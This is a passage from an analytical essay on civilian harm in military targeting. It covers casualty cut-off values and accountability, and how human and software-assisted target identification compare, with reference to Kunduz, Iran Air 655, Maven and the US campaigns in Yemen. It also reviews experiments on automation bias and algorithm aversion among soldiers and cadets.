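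Systematic errors don't cancel out. If ten of 200 strikes each kill 70 people, as the Hawija strike did, and the other 190 kill an average of four, the total is 1,460 deaths. Nearly half of those deaths come from ten strikes whose paperwork looked the same as the others'.

Each commander is responsible for his own strikes, and staying under the cut-off doesn't excuse him from asking whether four deaths were justified. But interviewing the commanders one by one can't explain the total of 800. Whoever set the cut-off at 10 had the most influence over that total. With a cut-off of 3, all 200 strikes would have gone to a higher headquarters. If that headquarters had refused a quarter of them, the expected total would have been 600.

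That person may be a general or a minister who never saw a target file and didn't choose any of the victims. An investigator could still ask him how many strikes he expected, whether he multiplied that number by the expected deaths per strike, and what he thought the campaign would achieve that justified the total. He might have good answers, since 200 strikes could shorten a war and save more than 800 people, but in the example nobody had to give any.

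### Bandura on words, Crawford on organisations

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways ordinary people do harmful things without feeling bad about them. These include displacing responsibility, diffusing it, and using euphemisms. His examples of euphemism included "collateral damage." He argued that people refrain from cruelty partly because they imagine how they would judge themselves afterwards, and that a bland name for the act makes that judgment milder.

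Bandura cited a 1975 experiment in which adults behaved more aggressively when the researchers described the activity as a game. That shows that labels can matter, but the setting was very different from an operations room. There seems to be no good experiment on whether officers approve more strikes when the form says "collateral damage" instead of "dead civilians". An analyst who fills in these forms every day may need a dry term to think clearly, much as surgeons do. The phrase probably matters more in public, where a spokesman can use it to describe a strike on a misidentified shelter as though someone had weighed the lives of the people inside.

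Neta Crawford, a political scientist, is concerned more with how regularly the deaths happen than with what people call them. In *Accountability for Killing* (2013), she distinguishes between genuine accidents, deaths that a commander foresees and accepts in a particular strike, and what she calls *systemic* collateral damage. Systemic deaths follow predictably from an army's rules of engagement, weapons and habits, even if nobody expected them on the day. A force that bombs houses at night on the word of one informant will sometimes kill families. Crawford holds the organisation responsible for these deaths because only the organisation can see the pattern and change the rules.

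Events in Afghanistan give her some support. Lieutenant General Stanley McChrystal, who had signed the 2009 instruction as director of the Joint Staff, took command of NATO's forces there a few months later and restricted air strikes on homes. By the UN's count, civilian deaths from air strikes fell from 359 in 2009 to 171 in 2010, even though the number of foreign troops rose. Other things changed too, so the new rules may not explain the whole drop. But if a commander can roughly halve the deaths by changing the rules, it is hard to call the earlier deaths unavoidable.

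Holding an organisation responsible is risky because an army can't feel shame or go to prison, and "the system failed" can be as soothing as "collateral damage". Crawford's argument is most useful when it leads to a named person whose job was to review the rules. In the example of the 800 deaths, that person is the officer who set the cut-off.

### Dorsey on numbers

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the lawyer Jessica Dorsey objects to turning legal and ethical judgments into thresholds and statistical models, such as the cut-off value. She calls this habit "quantification logics", and in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) she traces it from Vietnam to AI. In Vietnam, American officials used computers to score thousands of villages and measure how much of the countryside the government controlled. The scores looked like measurements but rested on subjective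 and sometimes manipulated reports.

Dorsey worries that a cut-off affects a commander's judgment in a similar way. It officially exists to send difficult cases up the chain of command. But once the cut-off is set at ten civilian casualties, an estimate of nine looks acceptable, and the commander may stop asking whether he could reduce it to two. The law requires him to take feasible precautions to reduce the harm before he asks whether what remains is excessive. A cut-off makes it tempting to skip that step, since he already has permission for ten.

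This is plausible, because people who see a number before making a judgment tend to shift their judgment towards it. But Dorsey doesn't measure how much this affects commanders, and parts of the method work against it. By the time an analyst calculates casualties at level 5, she has usually considered smaller weapons and delayed fuzes, and the worksheet shows her whether attacking by day would harm fewer people. Someone who followed the method honestly would have taken several of the precautions that Dorsey wants.

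### The case for writing the number down

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, has defended the cut-off on civilian protection grounds. She told Defense Daily that it is a "forcing mechanism". Without a cut-off or something similar, she said, nothing forces commanders to discuss, before they enter a new theatre of war, what level of civilian casualties is acceptable.

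A written number also helps investigators after a strike. If the form records an estimate of four deaths and forty people die, an investigator knows that something went wrong and can check the floor areas, the densities and the date of the image. A form that records only "civilian harm acceptable" leaves nothing to check. A signed cut-off also identifies the person who accepted that level of risk, which a campaign's other records rarely do so clearly.

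The question can still become a formality. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for air strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The American air commander later said that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all, according to a *New York Times* report that July. Commanders may have dropped weaker proposals to avoid asking, which the approval figures wouldn't show, but the approvals don't suggest that Rumsfeld hesitated much.

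The Pentagon abolished its cut-off values in 2018 and called this one of the lessons reflected in its new instruction, according to Defense Daily. Dorsey is likely to welcome this more than Holewinski, but it doesn't remove the problem behind the 800 deaths. Somebody still decides which headquarters may approve which strikes, and commanders still learn what their superiors will tolerate. Without a written limit, an investigator would have to reconstruct that tolerance from hundreds of separate decisions. If we accept that armies will keep killing some civilians, Holewinski has the better argument about accountability, though Dorsey may still be right about the effect on the person filling in the form.

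### Does it matter if a machine does the sum?

The casualty formula multiplies three numbers and needs no artificial intelligence. The Joint Chiefs designed the method to work on paper or in software, and analysts still learn it by hand. Course materials from the Joint Targeting School (2026), which trains American targeting staff, include a casualty worksheet and the tables of weapon radii. The school's syllabus from earlier in the year (Joint Targeting School, 2026) lists estimation software alongside them.

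If software only does the multiplication faster, the moral question about each strike stays the same, because the commander accepts the same four deaths whether the estimate took an hour or a second. But if that speed lets a staff prepare ten times as many strikes under the same cut-off, the expected deaths over a campaign rise from 800 to 8,000 without anyone relaxing a rule. Dorsey expects AI to worsen the older problem in this way, through speed and scale. Thresholds reportedly used in Gaza provided an immediate example of this concern.

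Automating the inputs would be a bigger change. Instead of using a table that assumes four people per 1,000 square feet in homes at night, a program might estimate the number of people in a particular house from phone signals and recent images. That could be much better than an average, but its errors could be harder to spot. For instance, it might miss families in a shelter whose phones have run out of power. Anyone can question the table's figure of four, but a commander who sees an estimate of zero occupants may not know that the program was counting phones.

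Software could also add up the expected civilian deaths across strikes, which the paper worksheet never did. A commander about to approve the 144th strike could see that the previous 143 were expected to kill 572 civilians, alongside the number of deaths found so far. A clerk could have kept the same total by hand in Vietnam. Someone would still have to decide who should see the total, and at what figure that person must stop and explain why the campaign should continue.

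## Do people choose targets more accurately without AI?

A careful estimate of civilian harm is little use if the staff have the wrong building. In McNeal's figures, misidentification was the main reason that pre-planned strikes harmed civilians. Software used to identify targets could therefore save the most lives or cause the most deaths. Which is more likely depends on how often people and programs get targets wrong, and on how many targets each puts forward.

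### How people misidentify targets

Most evidence about human error in targeting comes from American reviews of strikes that went wrong. Larry Lewis, who studied such incidents for the US military, reported in 2013 that misidentification was a leading cause of civilian deaths in Afghanistan. Soldiers often mistook innocent behavior for hostile intent.

According to the casualty files that Azmat Khan obtained, coalition forces bombed a building in Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015 after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. A later review concluded that the object was a child, who died in the strike.

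The files attribute only 4% of cases to misidentification. At the sites Khan's team visited, it was a factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. This gap is to be expected because a force that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will normally record a dead fighter. Nobody knows the true human error rate, since unnoticed mistakes count as successes.

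Many of these errors involve *confirmation bias*, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. In February 2010, an American drone crew in Nevada spent hours watching three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, which they suspected of carrying fighters towards American troops. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported seeing children. The crew disputed this, and the report that reached the troops on the ground described adolescents instead. Helicopters attacked the vehicles and killed up to 23 civilians. Military officials later told the *New York Times* that the crew had been handling dozens of instant messages and radio calls while watching the video. The crew in the 2021 Kabul strike likewise mistook an aid worker's errands for preparations for a bombing.

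Fatigue and poor information sharing contributed to the attack on the MSF hospital in Kunduz. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence in November 2015. The gunship took off in a hurry without the no-strike list, and then its data link failed. The coordinates for the intended building led the crew to an open field, so they chose the nearest large building that seemed to fit the description, which was the hospital. Later in the flight, the aircraft's system matched the coordinates to the intended building, but the crew stuck with the hospital. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. Campbell also said that troops were fatigued after days of fighting.

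In a 2022 study ordered by Congress, Michael McNerney and colleagues at RAND reported that American intelligence staff concentrate on the enemy, which leaves little capacity for studying the civilians nearby. Analysts who spend their time looking for weapons are more likely to find them than to notice civilians.

### Iran Air Flight 655

People can also choose the wrong target even when they have correct data. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

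The ship carried Aegis, then the navy's most advanced combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. But the navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis recorded a plane climbing steadily at an airliner's speed and sending a civilian identification code, and that the crew had to work out from this that it was an airliner. One crew member also saw a military code and reported an F-14 fighter, probably because he had left his equipment trained on the airport, where it picked up a different aircraft.

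After that report, other crewmen told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing. A crewman who checked the airline timetable overlooked the flight's listing. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide. Fogarty attributed the false reports to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that men under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

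Those 290 people might have lived if the crew had believed the altitude readings. But the crew seem to have misread the readings rather than distrusted them, so this is a doubtful example of algorithm aversion. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so someone had to read successive numbers off a small display and work out whether they were rising. The system was accurate, but its poor display meant that it did little to protect the captain from his crew's mistake.

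Nobody faced a court martial. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting liability.

### How accurate is the software?

Human-led targeting also missed a great deal because people did not review everything they collected. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes drones that filmed Iraq and Afghanistan around the clock, sometimes with no analyst reviewing the footage. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, says staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

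Maven's effect on speed is well documented. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the invasion of Iraq. CSIS also claims that Maven can speed up decisions without losing "analytical rigor", but it gives no accuracy figures to support this.

In the best-known public comparison, which Bloomberg reported in early 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so the comparison is out of date. In 2021, Air Force general Daniel Simpson described a worse failure, in which an experimental program that seemed about 90% accurate was right only about 25% of the time when the images came from an unfamiliar angle.

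More recent claims are stronger. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has built many of Maven's vision models, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving them to "meet or exceed human detection" among the programme's achievements. MeriTalk reported that by 2025 the agency had accredited two imagery models, one of them from Maven, under formal evaluation criteria. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, argues that the technology is mature and that the agencies are lagging behind because they still rely mainly on people.

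These claims may be true, but no public trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested them by giving analysts and a current targeting system the same material and checking their choices against known correct answers. The armed forces may have run such a trial in secret.

Even a good score in a trial could mislead. Bloomberg's figures cover the share of real tanks that each side recognised, but not how many tractors each side mistook for tanks, which is the kind of error that kills civilians. Suppose a program scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. It has classified 98.9% of the vehicles correctly, but 99 of its 189 flags, more than half, are false alarms.

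An analyst who watches only the vehicles leaving a known rocket depot would have a far better record, even with worse eyesight, because most of those vehicles are launchers. The program would do well there too. A fair test therefore has to use the same mix of targets and ordinary traffic as in actual use. A wider search usually makes accurate identification harder because a smaller share of the vehicles are targets.

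Results for one system are also weak evidence about another. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that critiques of one kind of military AI often don't transfer to other kinds. Praise may not transfer either. For example, one model's reliability at counting trucks is no evidence that a language model summarises intercepted calls accurately.

### Fewer errors per target, more errors in total

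In an invented example where the software is more accurate, a staff working without it nominates 100 targets, and 10% of them are wrong. With the software, the staff nominates 2,000, and 5% are wrong. But the reviewers have far less time for each file, so they catch a fifth of the errors instead of half.

| | Without software | With software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominations | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 10 | 100 |
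| Errors caught in review | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong targets struck | 5 | 80 |

The coalition hits sixteen times as many wrong targets, even though the error rate has fallen by half at the nomination stage. If reviewers never reject a good target, the error rate has also fallen among the targets struck, from 5.3% to 4.0%.

Most of that increase comes from volume. If the reviewers still caught half the errors, 50 would get through. To keep the number of errors getting through at five with the weaker review, the program could be wrong only about once in 320 nominations.

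Comparing the two columns is misleading if the software only brings forward strikes that the coalition would have made anyway, because the columns describe different amounts of fighting. If the coalition must strike 2,000 targets to win, the old method would eventually produce 100 errors, compared with 80 for the new one. This defence of the software fails if most of the extra strikes happen because the staff can now produce the files. A longer list may also contain weaker targets, since a staff will usually have found the obvious ones first.

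CSIS says that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year* cites a total of 13,000 targets in 40 days from Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars. Speed also removes a safeguard that the table leaves out. In a slow campaign, staff who discover that an old database caused Monday's mistake can check Tuesday's targets for the same error. If they strike 1,000 targets in a day, most of the mistakes from that database may have happened before they discover the problem.

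### Two American campaigns in Yemen

Two real campaigns offer a possible alternative to invented numbers. The United States bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen under President Biden, mostly in 2024, and again under President Trump from 15 March to 6 May 2025.

Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in the second campaign, compared with at least 258 in all American action in Yemen from 2002 until that campaign began, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025). The headline of Airwars' own analysis, *The U.S. killed almost as many civilians in 52 days*, makes the same comparison. Airwars' running total for American strikes since 2009, in *U.S. Forces in Yemen*, is 443 to 642 civilian deaths. Airwars doesn't appear to have published a separate total for the Biden campaign, but the Yemen Data Project, which tracks air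 raids, and Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights organisation, have. Mwatana visited strike sites and conducted 59 interviews for Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026).

| Who counted | Killed under Biden | Killed in the 2025 campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yemen Data Project | 21 | At least 238 |
| Costs of War | 5 | 208 |
| Airwars | No separate total | At least 224 |
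| Pentagon | None publicly acknowledged | 153, with 15 cases pending |

Deaths rose more than tenfold in both full comparisons. Introducing AI can't have caused the rise, because Central Command had Maven during both campaigns. Its version of Maven already drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and Bloomberg reported in February of that year that the command had used machine learning to find rocket launchers in Yemen.

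But the targets were different. Luca Nevola, an analyst at the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, said in AP's *New US airstrike campaign targeting Yemen’s Houthi rebels more intense than last* that Biden's strikes appeared to focus on mobile launchers and then infrastructure. Trump's strikes hit cities harder, probably to kill Houthi leaders. According to Yemen Monitor's *Shocking Report*, Airwars also found that civilian harm had moved from less populated areas to dense cities such as Sanaa and Saada.

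The first strike of the 2025 campaign shows why a death toll is a poor measure of accuracy. In a leaked group chat, Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, wrote that US forces had positively identified the Houthis' "top missile guy" entering his girlfriend's building, which had since collapsed (The Intercept, 2025). If Waltz was right, US forces identified their target correctly, and any neighbours who died were killed because someone decided to destroy the building anyway.

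The rules and the staff had changed too. In February 2025, CBS News reported that the administration had relaxed limits on air strikes outside conventional war zones. That March, the Pentagon cut an office for reducing civilian harm from about 200 people to 11, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* (2026). Wes Bryant, who used to run civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, told Airwars that the usual precautions were nearly impossible at such a pace in crowded cities, with no partner forces and little intelligence on the ground.

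Dividing the deaths by the number of strikes might at least correct for tempo, but sources disagree on how many strikes there were. The Yemen Data Project recorded 339 American strikes in 2025, more than in the whole earlier campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives 930 strikes for the earlier campaign alone, and quotes Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, who said Trump launched two to three times as many as Biden. These sources are probably counting different things, such as separate bombs in one case and whole attacks in the other.

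*Trump under scrutiny* (Airwars, 2025) lists 84 deaths at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a migrant detention centre in Saada, which together make up about two-thirds of Airwars' total for 2025. At the port, US forces meant to hit a fuel facility, so better recognition software would have made little difference. The attack on the detention centre looks more like the one on the Kunduz hospital. Finucane says that Red Cross officials routinely visited the centre and that Central Command should have known it was off-limits.

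The evidence from Yemen therefore can't show whether people or programs identify targets better. It does suggest that decisions about whom to attack, where and how fast, which people made in both campaigns, can change the number of deaths far more than a difference of a few percentage points in accuracy.

### What software could catch

The humanitarian case for AI is strongest when it is based on specific human mistakes. At Kunduz, a program could have compared the coordinates in the crew's last message with the no-strike list and raised an alarm in the minute before the gunship fired, though that check doesn't require machine learning.

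Software may also help catch outdated target data. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after CIA officers mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Software could compare every target file with recent maps, business listings and images, and send back any file that conflicts with them. It could repeat this check every morning for thousands of sites, which no staff has time to do by hand.

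A wider search can protect people as well as find targets. Before the strike on the cold store, the analyst looked at a few night photographs. A program could have checked every image of the site from the past month, including daytime ones that showed children. In 2022 Lewis, by then at the research organisation CNA, proposed tools of this kind to warn of civilians entering the danger area, spot changes since the collateral damage estimate, and recognise protective symbols such as the red cross.

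Tools that detect civilians don't need to be as accurate as a program that nominates targets. If one in ten of a detector's alarms is false, the usual result is another look at the building or a delayed strike. The delay may matter if the enemy is about to fire rockets, but most planned targets will still be there an hour later.

It is unclear how much of this the armed forces have built. CSIS says Maven can show information about civilian populations on the same map as its other data. But CSIS also lists six baseline capabilities from Palantir's documentation, and none is specifically for protecting civilians. The list, which is not exhaustive, includes target management and computer-vision detections.

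A civilian detector could also cause a new kind of mistake, because busy staff may start to treat no alarm as proof that a building is empty. If the families in the cold store stayed indoors and hung no washing outside, the detector would probably not have raised an alarm.

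## Do people keep their own judgment when software recommends a target?

In the invented example of 2,000 nominations, reviewers working with the software caught a fifth of its errors. Real reviewers might catch far more, or almost none. That depends partly on how much time they have and partly on what someone like the analyst in the cold store example does when a flag on her screen conflicts with her own reading of the photographs.

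*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and *algorithm aversion* means relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. Counting how often a reviewer agrees with the machine isn't enough to diagnose either one. A reviewer who rejects half of the machine's flags may be too suspicious or not suspicious enough, depending on how many of the flags are wrong.

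Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of *commission*, the analyst acts on bad advice, for instance by approving a strike on a shelter that the program has wrongly flagged as a weapons store. In an error of *omission*, she fails to act because the program didn't alert her, as might happen when software meant to detect civilians misses them.

Lawyers who write about targeting software mostly worry about automation bias. Dorsey and Bo, for example, say that cognitive bias, system error and speed can all distort human oversight. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that other lawyers repeat the claim about automation bias without evidence, and that research in other fields often finds people reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested either idea on soldiers.

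### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler ran the largest test, published as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel considered proposed strikes, with intelligence from either human officers or a close replica of a real decision support system for targeting. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

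In their abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers call this strong evidence of algorithm aversion. They also found that explanations reduced the aversion. A reader who summarised the paper under Schneier's post described these explanations as three points of source data. Shereshevsky himself goes slightly further than the abstract, saying the extra detail eliminated the gap. He also says they found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study.

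This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve anything a computer proposes. But the experiments compare trust in a machine with trust in a colleague, who may also be unreliable. Suppose that only 50 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and that officers approve 80 when a person recommends them and 70 when a program does. The lower number would count as aversion to the program in this design, even though the officers approved at least 20 unjustified strikes on its recommendation.

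The effect of explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. The gap could close because people trusted the program more or because they trusted the officers less, and either change is an improvement only if they end up approving better strikes. The researchers say that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI. The same research found that the best remedy is to have people check the output independently.

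The program could have listed the cold store's size, heat and night traffic as the reasons for flagging it. All three details would have been accurate, but they would have fitted a shelter just as well.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues used a task with a known right answer. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They had either seven or ten seconds to judge by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep the first answer or switch. Each cadet judged five easier pictures and five harder ones, with no advice on some rounds.

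Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had designed the experiment for a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The new study's comparison group was 702 people from that survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

The clearest result is for the easier pictures on which the AI gave wrong advice. The researchers estimate that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They also report 3.9% and 9.0%, but those figures seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right.

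The figures for aversion are harder to interpret. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that cadets were no less averse than the public. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their totals, 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are very close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice (about 524 and 1,560). If they counted all of those rounds, the 44.4% includes cadets who already had the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed. The real rate of rejecting correct advice could then be quite different.

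It is also unclear how often people switched at all. The descriptive tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the discussion of the results gives 6.5% and 11.6% for what looks like the same measure. The researchers don't explain the difference. In both pairs, the cadets' rate is roughly three-fifths of the public's, so the comparison between the two groups probably still holds.

On the lower measure, cadets switched after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser who had supposedly undergone "extensive testing", and after 4.6% from one still being tested. It made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The public reacted little to either description. The researchers treat this as a sign that the cadets' trust matched the adviser's reliability.

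The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so as far as one can tell, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one. Cadets were responding to a sentence about testing, which is reasonable if the sentence is true. In a real headquarters, the people who sold or bought the system might have written that sentence.

Because the advice was random, ignoring it is also not clear evidence of "aversion". Random advice on a two-way choice is right half the time, so people lose no accuracy by ignoring it.

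Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) claims more than the researchers do, since they say they can't prove that training made the difference. Cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, and they answered three years later than the public, after chatbots had become commonplace. They also knew more about AI and were much better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against the public's 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice in the statistical model, so the difference in skill may not explain the gap between the groups, but several explanations besides training remain.

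### Labels that made no detectable difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 trainee officers in Australia a more direct decision. Each played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and could click a mouse to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

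Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software. The labels were correct in some of these clips and wrong in others, but neither kind had a statistically significant effect on how often the cadets made the right decision. The researchers suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, partly out of habit and partly because the briefing had told them that labels could be wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the project, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

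The cadets may have felt confident, but they were often wrong. In one set of clips, a person walked out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera, and which object it was had by far the largest effect on the results. If one reads the published estimates as an ordinary logistic model, cadets watching the sharper footage made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle and about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera. An accurate label could have helped most in the camera clips, but there is no sign that it helped.

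The sample was also small, so the margins of error are wide. Labels could have raised or lowered the share of correct decisions by nine or ten percentage points. Across 2,000 targets, that would be about 200 decisions, so "no detectable difference" should not be very reassuring.

### Advice about whom to sacrifice

The 62 American cadets in the study by Tossell and colleagues spent three months with a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma with no agreed right answer. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to doing the reverse. Sacrificing all the civilians would result in the fewest total deaths.

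The cadets first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, the *utilitarian* option, which counts every life equally. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. By the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and one was less protective.

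Every group received advice, so a few cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. This can't explain many of the changes, since everyone who changed their answer after the second recommendation moved in the direction it favoured.

Several cadets with the robot said they didn't trust it on moral questions. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Yet cadets in the robot's group changed their answers as often as those in the other group. The cadets who wrote such comments may not be the ones who changed their answers, but asking officers whether they trust software is probably not a reliable way for an army to find out whether it influences them.

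### Why the results differ

In order, the four studies found aversion, some automation bias, no detectable effect and a large effect. Much of this makes sense if people rely on advice when they have little other information.

| Study | What people could check the advice against | Effect of the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Black Box Warfare* | The intelligence report itself, sometimes with supporting detail | Less willing to approve when it came from a system |
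| Kahn and colleagues | A picture, seen for seven or ten seconds | Wrong AI advice misled cadets about 8% of the time |
| Dobos and colleagues | Video of the person, for about 20 seconds | None detected |
| Tossell and colleagues | Their own values | About half changed their answer |

An experiment with civilian volunteers, reported by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, fits this explanation. The volunteers saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one image again without its mark and had to say which it had been. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. They couldn't check the mark again, so they had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion.

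An Australian gunner watching a man with a camera has better evidence than that. The analyst at the cold store may not, if the flag is based on phone records she can't search and messages in a dialect she can't read. The same person could therefore ignore a label on a video but defer to a score compiled from data she never sees.

It is harder to explain why the source of the advice mattered to the Israeli personnel but hardly at all to either group of American cadets. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* may have cared who wrote the report because they had no other way to judge it, whereas the West Point cadets could look at the wings. That wouldn't explain why a robot and a human influenced the other cadets equally, but familiarity might, since those cadets had worked with their adviser for three months.

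The hypothetical stakes also differed. The Israelis became more suspicious of the system as the expected civilian harm rose, while the aircraft silhouette task involved no risk to bystanders. In the dilemma with five options, people would die whatever the cadets chose, so refusing to act would not prevent deaths. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time with the same people, as would be needed to settle the question.

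### What the experiments leave out

In the experiments, each West Point cadet identified ten aircraft and each Australian cadet watched twelve clips. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* includes testimony from an Israeli intelligence officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. People may examine the software's four-hundredth recommendation less carefully than its first, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

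The participants also had no chance to get used to a system that is nearly always right. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people make significantly more automation-bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. For example, if a program makes 50 nominations a day and one in a hundred is wrong, an analyst who checks them all will encounter an error only about every other day, and by the third month checking will feel like a waste of time.

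A more accurate program can still let fewer bad targets through, even if its reviewers are less alert. If 10% of a mediocre program's nominations are wrong and alert reviewers catch half of them, five bad targets get through for every hundred nominations. If 2% of a good program's nominations are wrong and bored reviewers catch a tenth of them, fewer than two get through. Automation bias reduces the benefit of better software, but it would have to be severe to eliminate it. The danger is greater when conditions change after a program has been reliable for months, because reviewers will still be inattentive when the errors start.

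Superiors may also affect whether analysts use their own judgment. An officer who rejects a recommendation during a campaign may have to explain why the day's list of targets is short, while a cadet who rejects one in a survey faces no consequences. None of these experiments had a person in charge urging participants on, as Milgram's did. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could instruct staff to trust a system more than it deserves, and that the senior people who wrote the procedures would then be at fault. They suggest testing this with teams. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) makes a similar point about organisations, and notes that Vietnamese decoys often fooled Igloo White, the American network of sensors that directed bombing in the Vietnam War.

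Officers can distrust a machine's advice only if they know it came from a machine. The experiments told participants where the advice came from, but in Israel, reports to senior leaders did not show whether human analysts or software had produced the intelligence, according to the NZ Herald. Once an analyst has approved a software flag and put it in a file, the commander sees a human recommendation, which participants in *Black Box Warfare* were more willing to approve.

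The analyst may also be choosing from a list that a program has already cut down. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander looking at a screen full of buildings, with only one highlighted by the software and minutes of fuel left in the aircraft. The commander can reject that building, but probably won't ask about the others. Failing to ask is closer to an error of omission, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't detect such errors. Everyone in it looked at the same aircraft whether or not an AI had advised on it.

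Shereshevsky thinks the number of targets is a bigger problem than bias. The law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many alone, sometimes because they lacked the staff to find them. He imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Officers could judge all 50 correctly and still destroy far more of a city than the old process would have allowed. An experiment that tests judgment on one strike at a time can't detect this, because nothing goes wrong with any single strike. He admits that this part of his argument is theoretical, and that an army determined to destroy a great deal might do so without the software.

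### When distrust costs lives

If soldiers do tend to distrust targeting software, their distrust generally adds a margin of safety when the software recommends a strike and the alternative is to wait. It does not add safety when the software flags a reason not to strike, because they may dismiss a valid warning.

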